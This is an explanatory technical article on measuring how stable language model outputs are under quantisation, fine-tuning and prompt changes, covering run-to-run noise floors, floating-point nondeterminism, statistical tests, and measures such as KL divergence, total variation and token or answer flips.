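# Robustness of language model outputs to quantisation, fine-tuning and adversarial inputs

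## What is changed and what the output is compared with

A language model's robustness is the degree to which its outputs or scores stay the same under a stated set of changes to the model or its input text. People seldom run a model exactly as its developer tested it. Operators store its numbers with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware, companies train it further on their own documents, and users type prompts with spelling mistakes or odd phrasing and occasionally try to make it fail. Test results for the original model may not hold after such changes, so testers compare outputs before and after the change. That comparison is hard to set up without knowing roughly how a language model produces text.

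### Tokens, probabilities and forks

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens for Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For any stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next.

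Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with four candidate words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

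Decoding is the rule for picking the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. A setting called temperature divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Deployed systems mostly sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, but testers often prefer greedy decoding because it removes chance from the choice of token.

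Now suppose that rounding the model's weights lowers the score of "all" by 0.2 and raises the score of "the" by 0.2. "The" now scores higher, so greedy decoding writes it instead. Each later prediction depends on the words before it, so the two models are now continuing different texts. This often has little effect. In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), a test of a faster decoding method, tiny numerical differences made 161 of 2,700 generations diverge from the reference text. About two thirds of those later shared a run of eight tokens with it again, while the others did not do so within the 100 tokens generated.

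Some tokens affect the rest of an output far more than others. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took answers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, substituted other probable tokens at each position and generated the rest of the answer many times. They illustrate the idea with a question about the British head of state. An answer that starts by giving the current year as 2021 ends with Queen Elizabeth, while one that gives 2024 ends with King Charles. In one real case, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer until the 34th token, where a wrong name, Mia Sara, abruptly replaced it.

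Such forks appear less common when more continuations are sampled. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) ran 100 multiple-choice questions through two small models and sampled hundreds of continuations at each position. The mix of final answers barely changed along most of each text but shifted sharply at a few points, and much of the variation seen with fewer samples was sampling noise. Counting changed tokens therefore cannot establish whether an answer changed, since one token at a fork may be enough to change it and fifty synonyms may not.

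Divergence also makes the effect of rounding harder to measure, because once two models have written different words, a later difference may come from the rounding or from the different text before it. Teacher forcing removes this ambiguity. The tester generates an answer with the original model, feeds that answer to both models, and records which token each rates most probable at every position. (The term comes from training, where the model receives the correct preceding words instead of its own guesses.) Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, compared Qwen3-8B in this way with a copy stored at 5.7 bits per weight. They found that the top choice agreed at 98.1% of positions over 15 prompts and 6,531 tokens, and judged the remaining differences to be minor matters of style, such as synonyms and punctuation.

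Even a disagreement rate of 1.9% per token would leave only about 15% of 100-token greedy answers the same word for word, if disagreements were independent. Helcig and colleagues also take the even spread of disagreements along the text as confirmation that rounding errors do not compound, but teacher forcing restores the original wording after every disagreement, which removes the main way errors could compound. Because per-position statistics do not show how changed decisions build up when a model generates freely, as Felicio (2026) acknowledges in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, a tester needs both teacher-forced and free-generation runs.

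Even if quantising a model to 5.7 bits only rewords its output harmlessly, quantising it to 3 bits may do more. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares a 16-bit reasoning model with a 3-bit copy on identical text from mathematics problems. The two models' predictions differed most at branching positions, where the reasoning hesitates or takes a new direction, and hardly at all on tokens that carry out a calculation. Rounding this severe seems to have the most effect where a changed token is most likely to redirect the answer.

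### Four kinds of change

Quantisation rounds a model's numbers, usually the weights learned in training, so that they can be stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with eight billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. After quantisation, Helcig and colleagues could run the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.3 on two graphics cards instead of four.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small added correction, the product of two thin matrices. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods the main option for adapting large models, since retraining every weight for every task is impractical.

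A meaning-preserving perturbation is a controlled change to the prompt, such as a typo or a paraphrase, that leaves the correct answer and the information needed to reach it unchanged. Replacing "capital" with "largest city" is not meaning-preserving because it changes the question. An adversarial input is one that a person or program finds by searching, trying one input after another until the model fails. It may look like an ordinary typo or like gibberish.

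Quantisation and fine-tuning change the model's weights (LoRA adds to them), so a single change can affect the response to any prompt. Perturbations and adversarial inputs change only one prompt at a time. Zhang and colleagues use "adversarial robustness" to cover both spelling errors and deliberate attacks, which is common but awkward for testers because the two kinds of test measure different things. Testing with random typos estimates how often the model fails in ordinary use, while a search for failures estimates how badly it can fail, and the search's success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will meet those failures. The changes can also occur together, since a customer may well type a misspelt question into a 4-bit model.

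### Fidelity, task performance and robustness

The reference model is the original model at its original precision, and the altered model is the same model after quantisation, fine-tuning or both. Fidelity is how closely the altered model's outputs match the reference model's outputs, whether or not the reference model is right. Task performance is how often the outputs are correct or good by the task's own standard. Robustness, as above, is stability under a stated set of changes.

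Any of these can hold without the other two. For example, the question "What is the capital of Australia?" has the answer Canberra, and it can be reworded as "Which city is Australia's capital?"

| Reference model | Altered model | Altered model, question reworded | What holds on the original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | Melbourne | Fidelity only |
| Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | Task performance only |
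| Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Robustness to rewording only |

In the second row, the altered model corrects an error in the reference output, but a fidelity measure will count the difference as a fault. In the last row, the altered model is consistently wrong, so it would get a perfect score on a test that only checks whether its answers stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

These effects have been measured in real models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied six quantisation schemes to several models and found accuracy within about two percentage points of the 16-bit originals across seven benchmarks. Yet up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Roughly equal numbers switched in each direction, so average accuracy barely changed. Distance from the reference is also an unreliable measure of quality. Felicio compared two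 methods of pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, on the small model Gemma-3-4B. Both methods changed nearly the same share of most-probable tokens on a set of school mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while the other raised it by 4.8.

Some definitions of robustness combine several properties. Zhang and colleagues, for example, define it as a model's ability to maintain "performance, consistency, and reliability" across many kinds of prompt. Their formula is more useful than this wording because it separates three terms: a loss (a numerical penalty for error) on the original inputs, a loss on the perturbed inputs, and a distance between the two, with adjustable weights on the last two terms. As written, though, the distance compares losses rather than texts, so a model that exchanged one wrong answer for another at equal loss would count as perfectly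 consistent. A test plan therefore has to specify whether it requires stable scores or stable outputs.

Which property to aim for depends on why someone altered the model. People quantise a model to get a copy that is cheaper to run, which Dutta and colleagues call a drop-in replacement, so fidelity is the natural aim. It is reasonable to penalise the copy even for correcting the original's errors, because the operator examined the original and did not ask for new answers, and the rounding that happens to correct one answer can introduce an error on another prompt. Felicio points out that some systems also need agreement for its own sake, such as software that reuses stored answers or regression tests that compare one version with another.

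Accuracy alone may be enough where the benchmark closely resembles the real work, as Dutta and colleagues accept. Helcig and colleagues define a weaker and a stronger standard. "Task-lossless" quantisation keeps benchmark accuracy within the variation that random sampling produces anyway, while "distribution-lossless" quantisation keeps the next-token probabilities practically the same. A model that meets the weaker standard can still be more expensive to run. A copy of Qwen3-8B at 4.72 bits met it but wrote 2.2% more intermediate reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems, and the operator pays for those tokens. The copy at 5.7 bits showed no such increase.

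Fine-tuning differs because it is meant to change some outputs. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a general assistant to sort claims into the company's own categories. If the outputs on claims still matched the reference, the training would have failed. On arithmetic, general knowledge and requests the assistant should refuse, the insurer presumably wants the same behaviour as before. A single fidelity score over all of these would mix intended changes with damage. The tester therefore needs to list which behaviours should change and which should not, then judge the first group by task performance and the second mainly by comparison with the reference. Results on compression cannot replace these tests. Felicio, whose measurements do not cover fine-tuning in general, warns that adapters such as LoRA need separate checks.

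### Choices to fix before any test

A comparison first needs a reference, which consists of the exact release of the model, its numerical precision and the software that runs it. The software is easy to overlook. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) treats it as a setting in its own right and records the first token at which each program's output differs from that of a reference library. If the original model runs on one program and the quantised copy on another, the comparison measures the combined effect of quantisation and the change of software.

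The prompts need to be held constant, including their instructions about format. Nikolić and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 a multiple-choice test with an instruction to output only the letter of the answer. The model started reasoning in its response instead, and the scoring program often failed to find a letter and marked the response wrong, even though the model could generally answer correctly. The unquantised reference had the same problem, so quantisation did not cause the low scores.

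Decoding settings include the temperature, the length limit and how the software groups its computations. Greedy decoding alone does not guarantee repeatable text. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), which used greedy decoding, an exact repeat of the original set-up gave the same outputs. When the software checked four tokens at a time instead of one, the same model's output differed for 32% of 150 prompts by the 64th token and for 60% by the 128th. Two studies that cut answers off at different points would therefore report different rates for the same model.

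A study has to describe its changes in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. For quantisation, it should name the method as well as the bit width, since several methods produce 4-bit models of differing quality. It should also give the data and settings used for fine-tuning, and the kind of typos and number per prompt. For adversarial inputs, it should state which edits the search may make and how many attempts are allowed.

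Finally, the tester must decide what counts as the same output. Two outputs could count as the same if they have identical tokens, the same final answer, the same meaning in different words, or only the same score. This choice can change the result considerably. Dutta and colleagues counted only answers that switched between right and wrong. Including changes from one wrong option to another would have raised their count by 43% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark.

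## How much outputs vary when nothing has been changed

A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, even when its weights have not changed. The noise floor is the amount of this variation. If a quantised copy answers 1% of questions differently from the original, a tester cannot interpret that figure without knowing how often the original's own answers change between runs.

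In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured how much outputs vary with and without quantisation on the same 2,400 questions. They used two Cloudflare models that pick one option from a fixed list, and ran them on llama.cpp and vLLM, two common programs for serving models, and on a reference library. They first changed things that should not matter, one at a time, including restarting the server with identical settings, changing the batch size (the number of requests processed together) and swapping one kernel (a small program that carries out a single operation on the graphics card). They then compared quantised copies with the 16-bit original in the same software.

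| What changed | Decisions changed, 9-billion-weight model | Decisions changed, 27-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Serving software, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| One kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
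| Quantisation to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Quantisation to 4 bits changed far more decisions than anything above it in the table. The smallest 8-bit effect was 21 changed decisions, almost the same as the 20 caused by restarting an unaltered 4-bit server. But that 8-bit copy ran on llama.cpp, where a restart changed no decisions, so its own baseline is zero. A baseline taken from another set-up can therefore be too high or too low. One repeat may also be too few, because when Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger 4-bit model a third time, the number of changed decisions ranged from 4 to 22 depending on which two starts they compared.

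### Variation from random sampling

Repeated runs differ by design when the temperature is above zero. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt to two older models 20 or 30 times. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini still produced about 24 distinct texts per 100 runs, or five to seven per prompt.

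Benchmark scores vary less than the text of the answers, because a reworded answer often gets the same score. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, ran every model three times in each condition and found a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 percentage points. The difference between two runs varies √2 times as much as a single run, so two runs must differ by about 1.96 × √2 × 0.70, or 1.9 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This threshold is an average, and some models vary much more than others. The spread for Kimi K3 in its noisiest condition was thirteen times the spread for GPT-6 Astra in its quietest, although three runs give only a rough estimate of either.

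*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same questions, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the runs averages out prediction noise, but only adding more questions reduces data noise.

### Variation from rounding

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but leaves a second source of variation in the arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in a model as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition therefore rounds its result, which makes the total depend on the order of the additions.

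Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for "Canberra" is the sum of 1.00 and four contributions of 0.004. The exact total is 1.016. The score for "Sydney" is 1.01.

- If the computer starts with 1.00, the first addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00. The other three contributions disappear in the same way. "Canberra" ends on 1.00 and greedy decoding writes "Sydney".
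- If the computer adds the small numbers first, they make 0.016. Adding 1.00 gives 1.016, which rounds to 1.02, and greedy decoding writes "Canberra".

BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run models, keeps between two and three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. The total is about 1.008 if they add the two small numbers first, but exactly 1 if they add 1.0 second. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

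The order of additions varies between runs of the same program mainly because batch size varies. A server groups incoming requests, and its kernels split long sums into different pieces for different group sizes, to keep all the cores busy. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects the popular explanation that a graphics card's many cores finish in an unpredictable sequence, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one, gave identical results down to the last bit.

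Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 runs. The answers first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Other routine settings also reorder the sums. Serving software normally caches intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) tested three models on school mathematics problems in FP16, another 16-bit format, and found that switching this cache off changed the text on every problem. In FP32, switching it off changed no tokens.

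### How large the rounding effect gets

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under greedy decoding in 12 configurations: two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, with a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the configurations in BF16. The abstract describes this as "up to 9% variation", but a standard deviation of 9 points implies a wider gap between the best and worst configurations. The length of the model's answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

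Accuracy varied this much partly because the test is small. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the variation for the same model was 1.04 points. Models that do not write long reasoning also varied less, by under 2 points even on the competition problems. FP32 reduced the variation to zero or nearly zero in all these tests. FP16 usually helped, though it made one reasoning model less stable on the competition. Yuan and colleagues advise testers either to sample several times and report error bars, or to use FP32 if they rely on a single greedy run.

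Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities, rather than text, varied between runs. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other requests and compared tokens only up to the point where any run diverged, so that every run had the same preceding words. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked changed by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs. The large changes occurred at probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and grew with batch size. The pattern was much the same on four kinds of processor and for models from 270 million to 12 billion weights.

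The formula that turns scores into probabilities accounts for this. Rounding changes all scores by similar amounts, but a given change in score has less effect on probabilities near 0 or 1. With two candidate tokens, raising one token's score by 0.1 moves its probability from 0.50 to 0.525, but from 0.99 to only 0.991. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could therefore estimate sensitivity from the probabilities in a single run. For greedy decoding, the gap between the top two tokens is a better guide, because rounding is unlikely to change the choice of a token at 0.5 if the next most likely is at 0.1.

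### Serving software that gives repeatable output

Thinking Machines Lab also wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, they increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

Two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, have since adopted the idea. SGLang added it as an option within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in 50 trials, one prompt gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in the new mode, with an average slowdown of 34%. SGLang can also repeat a random draw from a stored seed, so the option works above temperature zero. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as optional and still in beta. vLLM first limited it to recent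 NVIDIA data-centre cards but now also supports it on older NVIDIA cards and some AMD and Intel hardware.

Lost speed is still the obstacle to making outputs repeatable. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, measured vLLM's batch-invariant mode at 0.55 times its normal throughput. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output slowed the whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%, and the paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why people mostly use the feature for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) tries to reduce the slowdown by padding batches to fixed shapes, so that most of the ordinary fast kernels add numbers in a consistent order.

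Running at half speed is probably acceptable for a tester who runs a benchmark once. But the repeatable output is only one of those that rounding could have produced. A batch-invariant server settles each near-tie the same way every time, but a different graphics card or program may settle it the other way. Lu and Ni therefore measured the variation caused by rounding alone by deliberately changing the order of addition. On Qwen3-8B, the resulting KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, was 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text. Quantising the same model to 4 bits gave about 30 nats per text.

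### Two 16-bit formats compared

The choice between BF16 and FP16 can change many of a model's outputs, so it is worth reporting. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and BF16 uses more for range. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in both formats on the same card, one prompt at a time, with greedy decoding. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs, but 49% to 100% of outputs differed between formats, depending on the model and the task.

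On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. It solved nine problems only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so correctness changed on 19% of the problems while accuracy changed by one point. It solved 18 problems in both formats, fewer than half of the 37 it solved in at least one. The 19% rate of change is higher than Dutta and colleagues found for any quantised model, although they tested other models on multiple-choice questions.

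The 19% figure is unlikely to be typical. Du and colleagues gave the model a bare prompt without the chat format it was trained on, which helps to explain the low scores, and a model that can barely do a task has more answers that could easily switch between right and wrong. Llama-3.2-3B scored 66% when given its proper format, and only 2% of its answers switched.

The results for code were very different. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same token sequence in both formats for only 26.2% of problems. But when Du and colleagues ran the programs, the outcome (pass or fail) was the same in both formats for 97.6% of problems.

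Near-ties between the two highest-scoring tokens explain much of the divergence. Du and colleagues examined TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, at the first token where its outputs split. The median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001 at that token, compared with 5.9 in outputs that never split. Rounding error inside the model was about the same in both groups. Recomputing only the last step in FP32, and only when the gap was tiny, raised exact agreement on the mathematics problems from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. The method stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from earlier in the computation dominate.

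### Testing whether a change exceeds the floor

Free text may have no right answer to count, and two samples from the same model already differ. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes distribution-based perturbation analysis, which compares the difference in outputs after changing the prompt or the model with the variation among outputs when nothing has changed. The test for one prompt, with 20 outputs sampled before the change and 20 after, runs as follows.

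1. Sample 20 outputs from the reference and 20 from the changed system.
2. Score the similarity of every pair of reference outputs. The 190 scores describe how much the reference varies by itself.
3. Score every reference output against every output of the changed system, which gives 400 more scores.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of scores. This is the effect size. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum.
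5. Pool the 40 outputs, split them at random into two groups of 20 and recompute the effect size. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
6. Count the shuffles with an effect at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000. If 11 shuffles qualify, the p-value is 0.012.

The shuffling works because, if the change had no effect, it would not matter which system produced which output. It also gives a baseline for the effect size, which is rarely zero in small samples even when the change has no effect. When Rauba and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer a medical question as a doctor, the effect size was 0.22 and not significant, but it rose to 0.32 and was clearly significant when they told it to answer as a comedian.

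Whether a change counts as significant depends heavily on how the tester measures similarity. Rauba and colleagues use an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compare the lists. With OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, none of four medical roles changed the answers significantly. With each of three other embedding models, all four did, even though the effect sizes were smaller. The choice of distance in step 4 also matters. Two of eight roles had a significant effect under Jensen–Shannon divergence, and all eight did under one version of energy distance. Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of roles stays fairly stable, which is true for the most extreme ones, but an auditor who needs a yes or no would get opposite answers. Testers should therefore fix both the embedding model and the distance before they see any results.

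The test's result also depends on sample size. With few samples the test misses real changes, and detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many samples. With very many samples it flags differences too small to matter. Since a quantised model is never exactly the same as its reference, a low p-value partly reflects how many samples were taken. The tester therefore needs to decide in advance how large an effect would be a problem. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference with this measure and this many samples.

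Testing many prompts adds false alarms. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of prompts. With 20 prompts and an overall threshold of 0.05, the threshold for each prompt is 0.0025, and a permutation test can produce a p-value that low only with at least 399 shuffles.

The test also assumes that the two sets of outputs differ only in the change under study. A useful check is to run the whole procedure on two batches from the reference, with a restart between them. Greedy decoding is unsuitable here because it can make every reference output identical. The reference then appears to have no variation, and replacing a single word with a synonym will count as a significant change.

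## Measuring changed tokens and changed answers

Once testers know how much a model's outputs vary on their own, they can measure how much quantisation or fine-tuning adds to that variation. Five measures are common. Testers calculate perplexity, KL divergence and total variation from the models' probabilities, and count token flips and answer flips by comparing the models' choices.

### Comparing two models on the same text

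All the measures except answer flips are computed one token at a time on a fixed text. In these measures, p denotes the reference model's probabilities for the next token and q denotes the altered model's.

Perplexity describes how well a single model predicts a text. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that really comes next, averages the logarithms, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm. For a text of T tokens, where yₜ is the token at position t:

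perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ) )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Comparing two models' perplexities can miss changes because increases and decreases in token probabilities cancel out. If the original gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the copy gives them 0.2 and 0.5, both models have a perplexity of 3.16. Dutta and colleagues plotted the log-probabilities from four quantisation schemes and found that they looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. Symmetric noise of any size leaves perplexity unchanged, but the generated text gets worse as the noise grows.

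KL divergence compares the two models' whole distributions. The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is weighted by p, so tokens with high probability under the reference model count most. KL has no upper limit, so a single token can dominate the total if its probability is high under the reference model and close to zero under the altered model.

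Total variation adds up the absolute differences and halves them:

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Total variation distance lies between 0 and 1. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the reference gives "Canberra" 0.50, "Sydney" 0.40 and "Melbourne" 0.10, while a quantised copy gives them 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10.

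- Total variation is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08 + 0) = 0.08.
- KL is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.42) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.48) + 0, or 0.087 − 0.073, which is about 0.014 nats.
- The most probable token has changed from "Canberra" to "Sydney", so this position is a token flip.
- If the text happens to continue with "Melbourne", both models gave that token 0.10, and this position leaves perplexity unchanged.

Over a longer text, testers average KL and total variation across all T positions. The token flip rate is the number of flipped positions divided by T.

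A full set of probabilities for a million positions can fill half a terabyte, so some papers store only part of it. *QDA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses an AI agent to search for the best way to quantise a given model, keeps only the reference model's 128 most probable tokens and merges the rest into one. Merging can only lower KL, and on nine quantised models it lowered it by at most 0.4%. Nikolić and colleagues also try a version that keeps each model's own top 60 tokens, rescales their probabilities and caps the penalty for a missing token at a fixed value. The two methods can give different values for the same pair of models, so KL values need to be reported with the method used to shorten the list.

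Rounding in the final scores also matters because it can give the top two tokens exactly equal scores. Felicio found that in BF16 this happened at a median of 1.16% of positions, and at up to 6.21% for some models and texts. When the alteration is very small, these ties account for most of the token flips. Calculating the last step in FP32 breaks the ties.

### Answer flips

To count answer flips, the tester grades the reference model and the altered model on the same N questions. A drop is a question that only the reference model gets right, and a gain is one that only the altered model gets right.

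answer flip rate = (drops + gains) / N

The measure became established in 2024, when developers mostly judged a compressed model by its benchmark accuracy. Dutta and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, collectively called drops and gains "flips" and proposed reporting them together with KL. They left out wrong-to-wrong changes partly because two models rarely make exactly the same mistake on tasks with open-ended answers, so counting these changes would inflate the total. Xu and colleagues had suggested a similar measure, label loyalty, in 2021 for compressed versions of BERT, an earlier language model.

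Wrong answers become right about as often as right answers become wrong, even though a wrong answer to a four-option question can become right in only one way and a right answer can go wrong in three. Dutta and colleagues explain this by saying that models are less confident in their wrong answers. On MMLU, Llama2-70b's top option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

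This explains part of the balance. Given 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, those rates produce 30 drops and about 53 changed wrong answers. If a third of the 53 changed to the correct option by chance, there would be only 18 gains. Dutta and colleagues report that the actual share is usually above a third, because the other options are not equally likely, but drops and gains need not be equal. A tester should therefore report them separately.

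A flip rate of zero can also mislead. Qamar and colleagues tested two small models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, on yes-or-no reading questions at every precision from 16 bits to 2. Accuracy stayed at 62.2% and no answer flipped, because both models answered "True" to every question.

### Why token flips follow total variation

People choosing between quantised models often have only a divergence figure from someone else's report and want to know how many token choices changed. In October 2026, Felicio measured this relationship on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The copies were changed in nine ways, including several quantisation methods, pruning, layer removal and random noise. The token flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total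 variation of 0.03 therefore means that about 3% of the top tokens changed.

A simplified case shows why the ratio is close to one. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, and the gap is the difference between their scores. Suppose also that small gaps of every size are equally common, with a share r of positions per unit of gap.

1. An alteration shifts each gap by a small amount d, as often up as down.
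2. The top token changes only if the gap was smaller than d and the shift went against the leader. The second condition holds half the time, so the flip rate is r × d / 2.
3. The probability that moves at a position is d times the rate at which the leader's probability rises with the gap. That probability climbs from 0.5 when the gap is zero towards 1 when it is wide, a total rise of one half. Averaged over all positions, the total variation is therefore also r × d / 2.

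Real text differs from this case in two ways. Small gaps are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that the two effects largely cancel out.

A token can flip only if the total variation at that position is at least half the top token's lead, but a total variation that large does not guarantee a flip. For a flip, the probability lost by the top token and the probability gained by its rival must add up to at least the lead, and neither can exceed the total variation. In the Canberra example, the lead was 0.10, so a flip needed a total variation of at least 0.05, and the actual value was 0.08. A shift of 0.08 towards "Canberra" would have had the same total variation without flipping the token.

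### Why flips grow with the square root of KL

KL converts into flips less directly. Halving the shift in the example, so that the copy gives "Canberra" 0.46 and "Sydney" 0.44, halves total variation to 0.04 but reduces KL to a quarter, from 0.0142 to 0.0036 nats. The square-root relationship follows in three steps.

1. Let ε be the size of the change to the scores. The gap between the top two tokens moves in proportion to ε, so doubling ε puts about twice as many positions within reach of a flip. The flip rate grows in proportion to ε.
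2. KL is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so "no change" is the lowest point of its curve. A smooth curve is level at its lowest point, and close to that point it rises with the square of the distance. KL therefore grows in proportion to ε².
3. If KL is proportional to ε², then ε is proportional to the square root of KL, and so is the flip rate.

The flip rate grows roughly with the square root of KL, so a model with a quarter of the KL has about half the flips. Google's Gemma-3 models come in versions trained to tolerate 4-bit storage. Felicio compared these with ordinary Gemma-3 models rounded to the same format and found that the specially trained versions had 0.29 to 0.57 times the KL and 0.55 to 0.77 times the flip rate. The square roots of 0.29 and 0.57 are 0.54 and 0.75, close to the measured flip-rate ratios.

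The square-root rule worked well up to about 0.25 nats, a range that included most of the 4-bit copies. Beyond that, flips increased faster than the rule predicts. With 2-bit weights, at least 94% of top tokens changed.

### Why KL values from different texts are hard to compare

Reports give KL as an average over positions, and averaging before taking the square root discards information about how the change is spread. For example, one four-token text might have a KL of 0.01 at every position, while another has 0.04 at one position and zero at the rest. Both average 0.01. But if the chance of a flip at each position is proportional to the square root of the KL there, the expected number of flips is proportional to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for the first text and 0.2, half as many, for the second.

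Real texts differ in this way. In worked solutions to school mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, whereas in encyclopaedia text the uncertainty is spread more evenly. Felicio found that, for a single model, changing only the text changed the number of flips per unit of √KL by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. Across all models and texts, the factor was about four. A single KL threshold for accepting a model would therefore be stricter on some texts than on others.

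Felicio also took pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the model with more flips had the lower divergence. In such cases, anyone using divergence to pick the model with fewer flips would pick the wrong one.

| What the pair had in common | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same original model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
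| Same original model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore adequate for ranking several copies of one model on one text. Dutta and colleagues had already found that ranking altered models by KL or by answer flips gives almost the same order on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

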